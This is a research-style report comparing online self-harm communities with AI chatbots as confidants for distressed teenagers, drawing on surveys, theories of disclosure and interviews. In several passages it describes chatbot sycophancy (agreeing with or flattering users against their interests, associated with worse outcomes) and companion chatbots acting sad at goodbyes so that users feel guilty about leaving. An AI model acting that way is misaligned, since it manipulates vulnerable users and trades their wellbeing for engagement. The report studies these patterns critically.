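# What online self-harm communities teach about teenagers who confide in AI

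## What self-harm communities and AI confidants are, and how many teenagers use them

Self-harm is intentional self-injury or self-poisoning, whatever the motive and whether or not the person intends to die. Many researchers, especially in North America, study a narrower category, non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI), which is deliberate injury to one's own body without intent to die. Suicidal ideation ranges from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts of suicide. A teenager may experience one of these and never the others. Many people who self-harm do not feel suicidal when they do it, but self-harm is still among the strongest risk factors for suicide.

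In Britain, an estimated 28% of girls and 20% of boys aged 17 report self-harm, and rates are rising in many countries. American surveys more often cover suicide. In 2023, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that 20.4% of high school students had considered attempting suicide and 9.5% reported an attempt (cited in McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*). The British and American figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to compare the two countries. McBain and colleagues also note that about four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services.

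### Self-harm communities

Teenagers who hide self-harm from the people around them have long told strangers about it online. Researchers use the term "disclosure" for telling someone or something about hidden distress or self-harm. A self-harm community is an online space where people who self-harm talk to one another. These communities have changed form several times.

Around 2000, most of these communities were message boards. Members wrote under pseudonyms and replied to one another in threads, and on many boards volunteer moderators removed posts that broke the rules. During the 2010s, much of the activity moved to image-based platforms such as Tumblr and Instagram. A "community" there was often a loose cluster of accounts connected by hashtags and recommendations, and a teenager could come across pictures of injuries without having joined anything. Peer support apps such as TalkLife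 returned to written posts and replies, now on phones and with moderation as part of the service. People who self-harm still use forums, social media and apps, so results from a moderated forum may not hold for an unmoderated image feed.

Criminal groups that befriend minors online and then coerce them into self-harm are different from self-harm communities, because their members seek control over victims rather than support from peers.

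### AI confidants

An AI confidant is any chatbot that a person tells about their private distress, whether or not its developer built it for that purpose. The chatbots discussed here run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and generate replies to what the user types.

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions, help with homework and write text on request. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI, Replika and Nomi act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations. The two categories overlap, since a teenager can talk to ChatGPT every night as if to a friend, or open Character.AI once for a joke. Far more teenagers use the general-purpose products. In a national survey by the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025, 59% of US teenagers used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini and 20% Meta AI, according to Scientific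 American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. A teenager who confides in AI is therefore probably using a product that most classmates use for schoolwork.

### How many young people confide in AI

The main national surveys are all American and come from three organisations. RAND, a research institute, ran the survey by McBain and colleagues already mentioned and an earlier one, reported in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025). Pew's results on emotional support are in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). Common Sense Media, an advocacy and research group concerned with children and technology, published a survey on companions, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), and then a broader census, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026).

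| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Use that respondents reported | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, first RAND survey | February–March 2025 | 1,058 people aged 12–21 | Ever sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| Robb and Mann | April 30–May 14, 2025 | 1,060 teenagers aged 13–17 | Uses AI companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
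| McClain and colleagues | September 25–October 9, 2025 | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17 | Ever used chatbots to get emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, second RAND survey | November 2025 | 1,009 people aged 12–21 | Ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | March 18–26, 2026 | 1,204 children aged 9–17 | Uses AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | About 32% |

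The last column leaves out the figure that made the most headlines, Robb and Mann's finding that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. They also found that 52% used one a few times a month or more. Their questionnaire defined companions as "digital friends or characters", but added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. They warn that some teenagers may have inflated the total by counting ordinary chatbot use, such as homework help. Robb told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, that the percentage was high enough to make him wonder about this. Even if 72% is accurate, it measures contact with a type of product, mostly for entertainment or out of curiosity. The relevant figure for confiding is the 12% who used companions for emotional or mental health support.

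Differences in wording probably explain most of the remaining spread. A 15-year-old who asks ChatGPT what to do about a quarrel with a friend has discussed a personal problem, so she belongs in the census figure of about 32%. But she may not think of the exchange as "emotional support", in which case she would answer no to Pew. RAND's researchers avoided clinical language so that 12-year-olds would understand the questions, and asked about feelings that nearly everyone has. Another survey, by The Rithm Project, found that 18% of American teenagers use AI for "personal and relational support", according to Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026).

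Comparing Pew's 12% with Common Sense Media's 37% would exaggerate the gap, because the two figures are shares of different groups. Pew's is a share of all teenagers; among those who use chatbots, it is 18%. Common Sense Media's is a share of children who use AI. They made up 86% of its sample, so 37% of them is about 32% of the whole sample.

The surveys also cover different ages. RAND's sample includes people up to 21, and 24.1% of respondents aged 18 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The published percentages imply a rate of about 16% for those aged 12 to 17, which is not far from Pew's 12% given sampling error (3.3 percentage points either way for Pew). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) also found high use among young adults, with one in five US adults under 30 reporting in February 2026 that they got emotional support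 from chatbots. Age cannot explain the high census figure, because that sample starts at nine and younger children were the least likely to discuss their feelings with AI. Among AI users, 29% of those aged 9 to 12 did so, compared with 48% of those aged 16 and 17.

The surveys may miss some of the teenagers most relevant to this report. RAND and Pew reached minors through an adult in the household, as did the 2026 census, according to *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026), a summary by SSRS, the polling firm that ran it. In Pew's survey, 1,458 families completed the questionnaire, while 449 parents did not consent to researchers contacting their teenager. A teenager who is hiding something at home may be less likely to receive the questionnaire or to answer it frankly. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but it would tend to make the figures too low.

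Use has very likely grown, though the size of the growth is less certain than it looks. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the press release for the second survey, describes the change from 13.1% to 19.2% as a rise of more than 40% over a year. But the first survey ran in February and March 2025, so the interval was eight or nine months. The second questionnaire also added "stressed" to the list of feelings, asked about "AI chatbots" instead of generative AI, and included Character.AI and Meta AI among its examples.

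Regular use did not rise. In the first survey, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly, or about 8.6% of all respondents. In the second, 42.8% of a larger group of users did, or about 8.2% of all respondents. If the two surveys are comparable, most of the new users had sought advice only once or did so rarely.

A cautious reading is that by late 2025 between one in eight and one in six American teenagers had gone to a chatbot for emotional help, and that by spring 2026 about a third of children aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or problems with AI, which is a broader category. None of these figures comes from a question about self-harm, so they cannot show how many teenagers have told a chatbot about it.

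### Secrecy, reliance and substitution

Among the users in RAND's second survey, 63.3% had told no one that they asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. These percentages come from fewer than 200 users, and they cover only secrecy about the chatbot. A girl might tell her mother that she feels low without mentioning that she has also discussed it with ChatGPT. Apart from a question about clinicians, McBain and colleagues did not ask whether respondents had told anyone how they felt.

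Most users (91.7%) rated the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that these ratings may partly reflect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

Frequent use is different from reliance, which means turning to one source of support so regularly that going without it is hard, or that it displaces other support. Common Sense Media asked children who use AI how hard it would be to stop for a month. Among daily users, 42% answered very or somewhat hard, so more than half expected little difficulty. The question covered every kind of AI use, including homework, so it is at best a rough guide to reliance on AI as a confidant.

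The census also counts agreeing that AI sometimes "understands me better than most people do" as a sign of dependency. One in four of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI agreed, compared with 3% of AI users who had not. But a child can feel understood by AI without depending on it, and the children who agreed may have felt misunderstood by people to begin with.

A related question is whether the chatbot takes the place of a person. It substitutes for people when a teenager tells it something that he would otherwise have told a friend, parent or counsellor. It supplements them when he talks to both. (Some teenagers would otherwise have told nobody, and for them the chatbot is neither a replacement nor an addition to existing support.)

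Across the whole population, young people seem to use chatbots alongside other help more often than in place of it. In the 2026 census, 56% of children said they would talk first to a trusted adult about feelings or personal problems, 32% chose a friend and only 5% a chatbot. In RAND's second survey, 27.7% of young people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had also consulted a chatbot, compared with roughly 17% of the others. The association held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and region. It may only mean that people in more distress look for help in more places.

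The children of most concern were more likely than average to say they would go to a chatbot first. Among those who often felt lonely, 14% would, as would 16% of those who rated their happiness at six or lower out of ten. Robb and Mann found that a third of teenagers who used companions had chosen to discuss something important or serious with one instead of a real person, although half of these teenagers had done so only once or twice. Interviews are better suited than surveys of this kind to finding out why.

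### Comparing the two

Self-harm communities and AI confidants both give teenagers a place to share things that their family and friends do not know. They differ mainly in who answers. Community members have usually self-harmed, and they reply when they are online, in exchanges that other members can read. A chatbot has no experience of its own and replies within seconds at any hour, with no other members present.

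Research on self-harm communities began about two decades before research on AI confidants, and it has focused on two processes that could plausibly occur with a chatbot too. One is normalisation, in which self-harm comes to seem an ordinary or expected response to distress. The other is interruption, meaning anything in an exchange that delays self-harm, turns a person away from it or leads them to another person for help. Some of what happens in a community depends on having a group, such as rivalry between members or the strain of looking after one another, and may be entirely absent from a private conversation with a chatbot. Such a conversation may also have hazards that no forum has.

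Interviews and questionnaires record why young people confide and how it felt. Analyses of forum posts and chat histories show what people wrote, but rarely what they did afterwards. Studies that follow the same people over time can help separate selection, where people already at risk seek out a space, from influence, where the space changes their risk. Inquests and lawsuits document individual cases in detail, but those cases are the worst ones. Experiments provide the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but they usually test small changes over short periods. Much of the research on moderated self-harm forums is British, with mostly female participants, while the surveys of AI use above are all from the United States.

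## Theories of why distress is told to strangers and to machines

Four theories help explain why a teenager might tell a stranger or a chatbot something she hides from her family. Five more deal with what happens after she confides, including whether she comes back the next night. Most of the nine are older than today's chatbots, and some apply only when other people are present.

### Why people disclose

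The online disinhibition effect is the tendency of people to open up, or to behave badly, more readily online than in person. *The Online Disinhibition Effect* (Suler, 2004) attributes it to six factors. Anonymity lets people separate what they write from the rest of their lives. Invisibility means they don't see the other person frown or look bored. A delay before the reply means they don't have to cope with an immediate reaction. People also partly imagine the voice and character of someone they can't see, so writing to that person can feel like talking to themselves. The other two factors are the sense that online life is a separate, make-believe place and the lack of visible signs of authority.

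Some of the six factors matter more than others when the subject carries stigma. *It's Just a Distance Thing*, which studies people who disclose sexual violence online, treats anonymity, invisibility and delay as the relevant ones. Suler also warns against assuming that people show their "true self" when they open up online. A girl who is cheerful at breakfast and desperate on a forum at midnight is showing two sides of herself, and neither is more real. He adds that people sometimes regret what they disclosed quickly and feel exposed afterwards.

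The theory predicts that people will disclose more when others cannot identify or see them. They should disclose even more to a chatbot, since no person is there to judge them. An early finding is consistent with this. According to USC ICT's *Pacific Standard Features ICT Findings Showing People Disclose More* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues found that people were more likely to disclose health information to a virtual human than to a health professional, which Lucas attributed to the sense that no one was judging.

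Later research has not supported this as a general rule. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett et al., 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones and found no significant difference in how much people disclosed. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi et al., 2026), 373 adults imagined a mental health consultation with a doctor in person, a doctor by text or a chatbot. The chatbot did not make them feel less inhibited, and they were most willing to disclose face to face.

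That experiment is weak evidence about teenagers. Its participants were 44 years old on average, the consultation was imaginary, and they considered whether to answer a question about seeing or hearing things that others did not. Many of those assigned to text with the doctor thought they had been chatting with a machine. Results from a first meeting may also be misleading. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, people told a social robot more and more over ten conversations, although the same researchers had earlier found that people shared more with a human than with a robot.

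All these experiments also assigned participants a listener, whereas a teenager who confides in ChatGPT has chosen it, perhaps because the alternative was telling nobody. People may on average be no more open with a machine than with a person, even if those who dread being judged are much more open with a machine.

Theories of stigma start from the fear of telling another person about self-harm. The listener may be shocked, think less of the teller or pass the news on, and the teller cannot take back what was said. If this fear is what keeps people silent, those who feel most ashamed should value and use chatbots most.

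*Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions among 395 users of Ash, a chatbot built for emotional support. Two of the four researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Users who described shame or stigma as a barrier to therapy rated Ash 0.45 points more helpful on a five-point scale, but they did not use it more. Users who had trouble finding or affording a therapist did use it more. Shame was linked to higher helpfulness ratings only among people who had already seen a mental health professional.

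Shame may therefore affect how much someone values a chatbot more than how often she uses it. But everyone in the sample was already using Ash, so the researchers could not tell whether shame had led them to start. Only 23 of the 395 participants were under 25, and none were minors.

Besides fearing stigma, a person in distress may worry that telling someone will burden the listener. This worry is central to the theory that Van Orden, Witte and colleagues (2010) set out in *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide*. They propose that the most dangerous form of suicidal desire arises when two states occur together and seem hopeless: thwarted belongingness, a feeling of being cut off from others, and perceived burdensomeness, the belief that others would be better off without you.

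This theory is about suicidal desire, and it applies only indirectly to self-harm without suicidal intent. It doesn't directly cover disclosure either, but it is easy to extend. A boy who believes he is already a burden on his parents will avoid adding to that burden by telling them about his distress, but he can confide in a chatbot because it cannot worry about him.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Their most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%). Fear of being judged or misunderstood came next, well ahead of the cost of professional help (30.7%). Only 40.1% had no one they trusted to talk to, so many of those who feared being a burden did have someone.

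Not wanting to worry your mother is a much milder thought than believing she would be better off without you, and the survey question does not separate the two. The underlying theory is also disputed. A meta-analysis of 122 samples, also titled *The interpersonal theory of suicide*, found that the predicted combination of states was associated with suicidal ideation, but the effects were modest and other combinations of the same variables predicted risk about as well. *The emperor's new clothes* (2019) argues that the theory's popularity is unwarranted and describes as surprising researchers' embrace of an account built on three internal factors.

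The account of disclosure can still hold despite this criticism, because it depends only on the ordinary claim that people keep quiet to protect others. Research from before chatbots gives that claim some support. *Long-Term Condition Self-Management Support in Online Communities* notes that people with chronic illnesses sometimes don't use the support available from family and friends because they want to stay independent, and suggests that online communities may protect those relationships.

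Social compensation theory holds that people who are lonely or get on badly with those around them go online to make up for what they lack. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) applies this theory to chatbots. In its experiment, the adolescents who preferred a warmer, more human-sounding chatbot had poorer relationships with family and peers and more stress and anxiety. The Common Sense Media census is consistent with the theory, since children who often felt lonely were more likely than others to say they would take their feelings to a chatbot first.

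Compensation and burdensomeness make different predictions about which teenagers confide in strangers or machines. If compensation is the main reason, those with the fewest people to turn to should confide most. If burdensomeness is, having loving parents offers less protection than one would expect, because they are the people a teenager most wants to spare. Both could be right about different teenagers, who would then need different help. More company might help a lonely teenager, but it would do little for one who already has people to turn to and won't confide in them.

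### What happens after disclosure

According to social learning theory, people learn behaviour by watching others, particularly those who resemble them, and by noticing its consequences. Contagion is the narrower claim that self-harm spreads from person to person in this way. A newcomer to a self-harm community meets people her own age for whom self-harm is a familiar response to a bad day.

Adolescents conform to their peers more readily than adults do and care a great deal about belonging (Ndour and Foulkes, 2025, *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*). This suggests that newcomers will gradually come to behave like the members they identify with. In a community where most members are trying to stop self-harming, that influence could move newcomers towards stopping too.

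Anonymity may strengthen the pull of the group, which seems to contradict Suler. *Self-control in Online Discussions* summarises an explanation called the social identity model of deindividuation effects. According to this model, people follow different norms depending on whether they think of themselves as individuals or as members of a group. When members cannot see one another, they notice what they have in common more and their personal differences less.

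*The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016) combined 13 articles and found a small average link between anonymity and conformity (0.16), which was larger when people could not see each other (0.33). The two theories are compatible if they refer to different norms. A teenager using a pseudonym may feel less bound by her family's expectations and also more bound by the forum's.

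Attention can also act as a reward. Ndour and Foulkes describe how likes, comments and new followers signal acceptance, and suggest that young people may come to associate their own mental health problems with approval. They acknowledge that much of this is inferred from research on adolescent development.

Attention might reinforce writing about distress, which could help a teenager, or it might reinforce the distress and the self-harm. The second version of the theory is more worrying, and it holds only if serious posts get more attention than mild ones, which would teach a member that getting worse gets her noticed. A chatbot answers every message, so nobody has to get worse to receive a reply. But if its replies to despair are longer and warmer than its replies to good news, a teenager could still learn a milder form of the same lesson.

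Co-rumination means repeatedly discussing problems with someone and dwelling on the bad feelings without moving towards action. Psychologists developed the concept from close friendships between adolescents, where it tends to go with both greater closeness and lower mood. The people doing it find it hard to notice because the conversations feel supportive. The theory predicts that whether the talk moves towards action matters more than how much of it there is.

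Some of Varadarajan and colleagues' results fit this theory. Participants whose chatbot more often helped them organise their thoughts reported better outcomes, and among the 98 who answered the relevant question, this was the behaviour most closely associated with having delayed acting on suicidal or self-harm urges. Sycophancy, which 73.8% of participants had encountered, was most strongly associated with bad outcomes. These are correlations in adults' self-reports, so people who felt worse may have remembered the chatbot less favourably. Still, under the theory, a partner who agrees with every gloomy conclusion and never gets tired would be close to the worst one to confide in.

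Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. Kim and colleagues draw on an account by Nicholas Epley and others in which one cause is social motivation, meaning that people who want company are quicker to see a mind in whatever responds to them. On this account, lonely teenagers should find a chatbot more human than contented teenagers do, and first-person, affectionate language from the chatbot should increase the effect.

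People seem to feel closer when they believe they are talking to a mind. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* found that AI-written replies created more closeness than human-written ones, but only when the AI replies were labelled as human. In another experiment, reported in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people told a chatbot more when researchers introduced it as a person.

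People usually grow closer by exchanging confidences, so a chatbot that talks about feelings of its own might have a similar effect. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites some studies in which users shared deeper thoughts with a chatbot that disclosed things about itself, and others in which this failed to create intimacy.

Labels are not the whole story, because people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing perfectly well what it is. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, offer an explanation based on Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers. They argue that users experience a kind of reciprocity, and divide it into three components:

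- Contingent communication: the reply answers what this user said just now.
- Relational continuity: earlier conversations seem to form a shared past.
- Perceived subjectivity: a stable name, manner and apparent preferences make it seem that someone is there.

Older technologies had only some of these components. A character in a novel can have a rich personality but cannot reply to a reader. ELIZA, an early chat program, replied to its users but did not normally build up a history with them. A companion chatbot can combine all three, and the user does not have to believe it is conscious.

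If a chatbot forgets a user's history or changes its manner after an update, the account predicts that she will react as if a relationship had been damaged, even though the service still works. Anthropomorphism alone does not predict this as clearly. Namvarpour and colleagues do not claim that reciprocity by itself causes attachment or dependence. They derived the account from posts about attachment, so those posts cannot serve as an independent test of it.

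### A community and a chatbot, feature by feature

The features below are typical ones, and individual sites and products vary.

| Feature | Self-harm community | AI confidant |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | A pseudonym hides the writer from other members, though someone who knows her may recognise details | No other user sees the conversation, but the company may hold an account name, an email address and the text |
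| Speed | Minutes in a busy group chat, often hours on a forum | Seconds, at any hour |
| Shared experience | Most members have self-harmed, and some have stopped | None, although the chatbot can produce sentences that sound like experience |
| Audience | Anyone in the group, including silent readers, and sometimes the public | Normally only the user |
| Group norms | Members pick them up from one another and enforce them | No group; the company's training and settings shape the replies, and the user's own prompts can shift them |
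| Moderators | Volunteers or staff on some sites, nobody on others | Automated safeguards, with human review in some cases |
| Memory | Old threads stay on a forum for everyone to read; members remember one another unevenly | Depends on the product and its settings; may recall details across conversations or lose them |
| Chance to help others | Central to many communities | None |
| Tendency to agree | Varies; members can contradict one another | Often high |

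Reply speed affects what kind of support people get, even from other humans. Li (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Peer Support*, compared 20 forums and 20 group chats for people with mental health problems in China. The forums provided more information and emotional support, while the group chats provided more companionship. Li also cites earlier measurements in which the average reply took almost 24 hours on university forums, while nearly 60% of messages in WhatsApp groups had a reply within a minute. Neither figure comes from a self-harm community, so they give only a rough idea of the contrast.

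Suppose a 15-year-old writes a message at one in the morning. She has had a terrible day, she feels like hurting herself, and nobody at home knows.

A teenager posts about her distress on a forum under a pseudonym. A moderator may check the post before it appears, or may not see it until morning. A few members who are awake read it, but most of them don't reply. She may wait an hour or all night for a response. The main weakness of a forum is that she may be alone when the urge to self-harm is strongest. But Suler observes that a delayed medium lets people put something painful "out there" and leave it behind, so she may be able to fall asleep after posting.

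By breakfast she has three replies. One member felt the same last year and describes what has changed since. Another asks if she is safe. A third member has had a bad night too and writes mostly about that. A moderator has added a crisis referral.

She may come back the next evening because she wants to see whether anyone else has answered and is worried about the third member. Writing to help him may make her feel less like a burden, but it may also leave her, at 15, feeling responsible for a stranger's safety. If her post drew more attention than anything else she has written there, reinforcement theory predicts that she will write another like it.

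Now she types the same words to a chatbot. No person sees them unless the company's safeguards flag the conversation for review or send an alert. The chatbot replies within seconds, probably saying it is sorry she feels this way, giving a helpline number and asking what happened. She tells it about her day. By half past one they have exchanged twenty messages, which could take a week on a forum.

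How those twenty messages affect her depends on the chatbot's replies. If she writes that her friends obviously hate her and the chatbot asks what they did, the conversation may end with a plan to talk to one of them. If it agrees that she deserves better friends, the conversation may repeat the same points until she is too tired to type.

Her reasons for returning are different from those on the forum. She returns because she felt relief almost at once and can get it again tomorrow even if nobody else is awake, not because someone is waiting for her or she owes anyone a reply. If the product has a memory, it may ask how things went with her friends, giving her the start of a shared history with it.

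### Which predictions carry over to AI

Most theories of why people disclose distress to strangers online assume a listener but not a group, so most of their predictions about forums should also apply to chatbots. The idea that people confide where they feel less of a burden should apply more strongly to chatbots, because a chatbot, unlike a forum member, can't be upset by what it reads. Zhou and colleagues found that people feel less guilt and less moral concern towards artificial partners, which may make it easier to confide in one. But Namvarpour and colleagues found posts by users who felt guilty about leaving a companion chatbot that acted sad when they said goodbye, so a product can bring back the sense of being a burden.

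Only some of Suler's factors apply to chatbots. Invisibility does, and so does the habit of imagining a voice for an unseen correspondent, which looks very much like an early description of perceived subjectivity. Delay does not, because a chatbot reacts immediately. Users can presumably tolerate this because they can roughly predict the reaction.

Social learning, contagion and conformity depend on peers. A chatbot has never self-harmed, cannot be the same age as the girl confiding in it, and offers no group membership that she could lose. In a conversation with a chatbot, she also has no rivals to compete with over who is most unwell, and no audience to reward her with attention.

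An online community can normalise self-harm simply by showing a teenager how many others do it. A chatbot cannot show her those numbers, but its replies to her can treat self-harm as an understandable thing for her to do, night after night. Whether such replies alone can normalise self-harm is an open question that theory alone cannot settle.

Co-rumination applies partly to chatbots. A chatbot has no troubles of its own to add, so the exchange is less mutual than one between friends, but a teenager can still go over the same problem repeatedly. There is also less to interrupt the repetition than with a friend, who gets bored, goes to bed or says that they have been over this already.

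### The case that a chatbot is not a community

One can object that self-harm forums and chatbots are only loosely alike. People type private things into both, but they also do that in diaries and search engines, and nobody treats a diary as a small community. The worry about self-harm communities has largely been about groups, with their shared images, norms and rivalries. The benefits that members value, such as hearing from someone who has stopped or being of use to somebody else, also come from the group. Without the group, neither the harms nor the benefits would have a cause. Research on forums would then be of little use for understanding the harms or benefits of chatbots, and it might even mislead safety teams into looking for contagion between users who have no contact with each other.

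Li's results support this. If support changes between a forum and a group chat, both full of people with similar problems, it must change much more between either of them and a machine. Zhou and colleagues found that people regard artificial partners as less likeable, less competent and less socially present than human ones.

A chatbot also differs from a forum in who controls it. A forum's norms develop through thousands of exchanges, and moderators have only limited influence over them, whereas a company can change how its chatbot responds to self-harm for millions of users in one update. On this view, a chatbot would be better compared to a helpline where one operator answers every call.

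The objection is right that findings about group life, such as rivalry between members or how moderators calm a thread, can't be applied directly to a private conversation with ChatGPT. The objection is less convincing about disclosure, because shame and the fear of being a burden exist before the teenager has chosen where to write. A chatbot's words can also do harm despite its lower social standing. In the same review by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on artificial partners about as much as on human ones when something was at stake, so a user may think of a chatbot as less than a person and still act on what it tells her.

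A teenager who confides in an AI also loses the protection of a group. When one forum member gives a 15-year-old terrible advice, another can object, and she can read both. In a private chat, only the teenager who asked for help is in a position to notice a bad reply.

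## What people say when asked why they confide online or in AI

One way to test these theories is to ask people why they confide where they do, and three studies have asked users of self-harm communities. *Exploring the Use and Effects of Deliberate Self-Harm Websites* (Harris and Roberts, 2013) drew on questionnaires from 329 users of 20 websites, most of them living in Britain. *Exploring the Therapeutic Affordances of Self-Harm Online Support Communities* (Coulson, Bullock and Rodham, 2017) used written answers from 94 members of two forums and a Facebook group. In both surveys, more than nine in ten respondents were female, and the average age was about 23. *Motivations and perceived harms and benefits of online communication about self-harm* (Thorn, La Sala and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 people in Australia aged 18 to 25 who had self-harmed and had recently communicated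 about it on social media.

### Why people go to self-harm communities

Of the 295 people who told Harris and Roberts when they had first looked at a self-harm site, 90.5% had already begun to self-harm, and more than half of that group had been self-harming for over a year. Jacob, Evans and Scourfield (2017), in *The influence of online images on self-harm*, interviewed people aged 16 to 24 and found that many had started with a general search to make sense of what they were doing and came across communities later. A few had been looking for help with distress when self-harm came up in the results.

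Harris and Roberts asked open questions about why people used the sites and sorted the answers into themes. From most to least common, the themes were:

1. Getting help and support.
2. Feeling less isolated and belonging to a community (about half of participants).
3. Expressing feelings, or finding a distraction from the urge to self-harm.
4. Helping others, often in return for help received earlier.
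5. Looking for tips or for material that would bring on the urge (about 10%).

They gave only rough shares because sorting free text into themes involves judgement. Coulson and colleagues did publish counts, using five categories from an earlier study of how people with chronic pain use social media.

| Category | Share of members who mentioned it | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | 88% | Contact with others who self-harm, and feeling less alone |
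| Adaptation | 51% | Turning to the community when circumstances required it, such as during a relapse, at night or on a waiting list |
| Exploration | 47% | Learning about self-harm and about other ways to cope |
| Narration | 46% | Writing about their own experiences and reading about other people's |
| Self-presentation | 39% | Controlling what they revealed, mostly through anonymity |

The 88% counts everyone who mentioned company anywhere in the questionnaire, which also asked what benefits and problems members had found, so it doesn't show that 88% joined for company. The categories were also fixed in advance, so a reason that fit none of them could not appear as a separate result. But the two surveys used different methods and both put contact with similar people at or near the top, so that finding is fairly solid.

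Neither survey has a category for sparing other people, but *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* reports that reason. This national survey questioned 1,893 people who had experienced self-harm or suicidality or had supported someone who had. Of these, 14.1% had used social media to seek support for self-harm or suicide. Their most common reasons were meeting people with similar experiences, free and easy access, and being able to ask for help without feeling like a burden.

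Thorn and colleagues heard the same in interviews. Their participants had been unable or unwilling to talk to the people around them because they expected a bad reaction or had already had one. A 20-year-old feared that family members would react badly and make matters worse, and worried about burdening even close friends. Writing online brought this person some relief because other people could see and acknowledge the distress.

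The systematic review *Effectiveness, acceptability and potential harms of peer support for self-harm* reports that users of online peer support had often faced stigma and poor treatment in conventional services and were looking for an alternative.

### What they find when they get there

Anonymity made posting easier for Thorn's participants and kept parents out, but it also led participants to value the replies less. They wondered whether strangers really cared, preferred to hear from people they had got to know, and were more likely to answer someone familiar. Both those seeking support and those giving it would rather have talked by phone, by video or in person. Suler's account of disinhibition explains why people write to strangers better than it explains why a stranger's answer can feel unsatisfying.

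How much anonymity people had depended on the site. Some members of the Facebook group in Coulson's survey worried that friends would see they had "liked" a page about self-harm.

People who go online to avoid being a burden can end up burdening someone else. An 18-year-old told Thorn and colleagues about a person who sent constant messages and threatened suicide when replies were slow. The participant lost sleep, did worse at school and eventually blocked the sender. Many people who write about self-harm seem aware of this risk. In *Motivations and deterrents for posting and responding*, a British survey of 194 people aged 16 to over 65, the most common reason for not posting was concern about triggering others. The main reason for not replying was lacking the emotional capacity to deal with the material.

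Thorn's interviews also help explain why normalisation is hard to judge from outside. Participants had felt defective because they self-harmed, and finding people who considered it understandable helped them. But this acceptance became harmful when a group treated self-harm as the normal way to cope, because members then had little reason to try anything else. Some participants described members comparing how badly off they were. A 22-year-old said keeping the group's empathy had depended on continuing to self-harm or to post about it.

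What people want from a community can change over the years. One 19-year-old at first looked for others who were self-harming, and later for people who had been through it and were doing better.

About 40% of Harris and Roberts's participants said the sites had led them to self-harm less. Just under a third reported no effect, and a similar number said they self-harmed more. The researchers recruited participants on the sites and warn that they probably missed people who had felt worse and left. The true balance may therefore be less favourable.

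### Why young people take distress to a chatbot

Hopelab, a US organisation concerned with young people's mental health, worked with the Center for Digital Thriving at Harvard in spring 2026 to ask 30 people aged 14 to 22 about AI. Nineteen were high school students in focus groups, some of whom strongly opposed using AI for emotional support. The other 11 already used it that way and gave individual interviews. Hopelab did not select people who self-harm, and did not count or rank the six reasons it drew from the conversations:

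- **Sparing other people.** One participant stopped telling a friend about relationship troubles after the friend went through a breakup and did not want to hear about conflicts.
- **No judgement and no leaks.** Several participants distrusted people and felt that nothing they told a chatbot could be used against them.
- **Feeling understood.** Some said the replies took them more seriously than their friends did.
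- **Immediate answers.** One young woman had asked for help with stress at about four in the morning.
- **A neutral opinion.** Participants asked whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel, since friends tend to take sides.
- **Concrete advice.** A teenage boy who was nervous before a football match got several ways to calm down from a chatbot, while his father told him to focus on the game.

The friend in the first example had set a limit, and the participant respected it. Confiding in a chatbot was considerate here, and calling it a symptom of low self-worth would miss that. The belief behind the second reason is less well founded. One young adult pointed out that a ChatGPT log can be deleted, but Hopelab notes that companies can suffer data breaches and use what people tell them for their own purposes.

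Feeling understood is the most surprising of the six because it is so close to what people value in self-harm communities. A young Black woman talked to ChatGPT about racial slights that her white best friend would not have understood. A young Latino man preferred it to a therapist because it replied as if it had been through the same thing. Both presumably knew that ChatGPT has no life experience, so text that sounds like shared experience can apparently provide some of the comfort of the real thing.

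Participants also noticed drawbacks. One became irritated when friends took time to answer. A teenage girl asked why anyone would talk to a person who might disagree once they had something that always agreed. Another participant found ChatGPT more thorough than people but still said that "people have AI beat for emotional warmth, honesty, and closeness".

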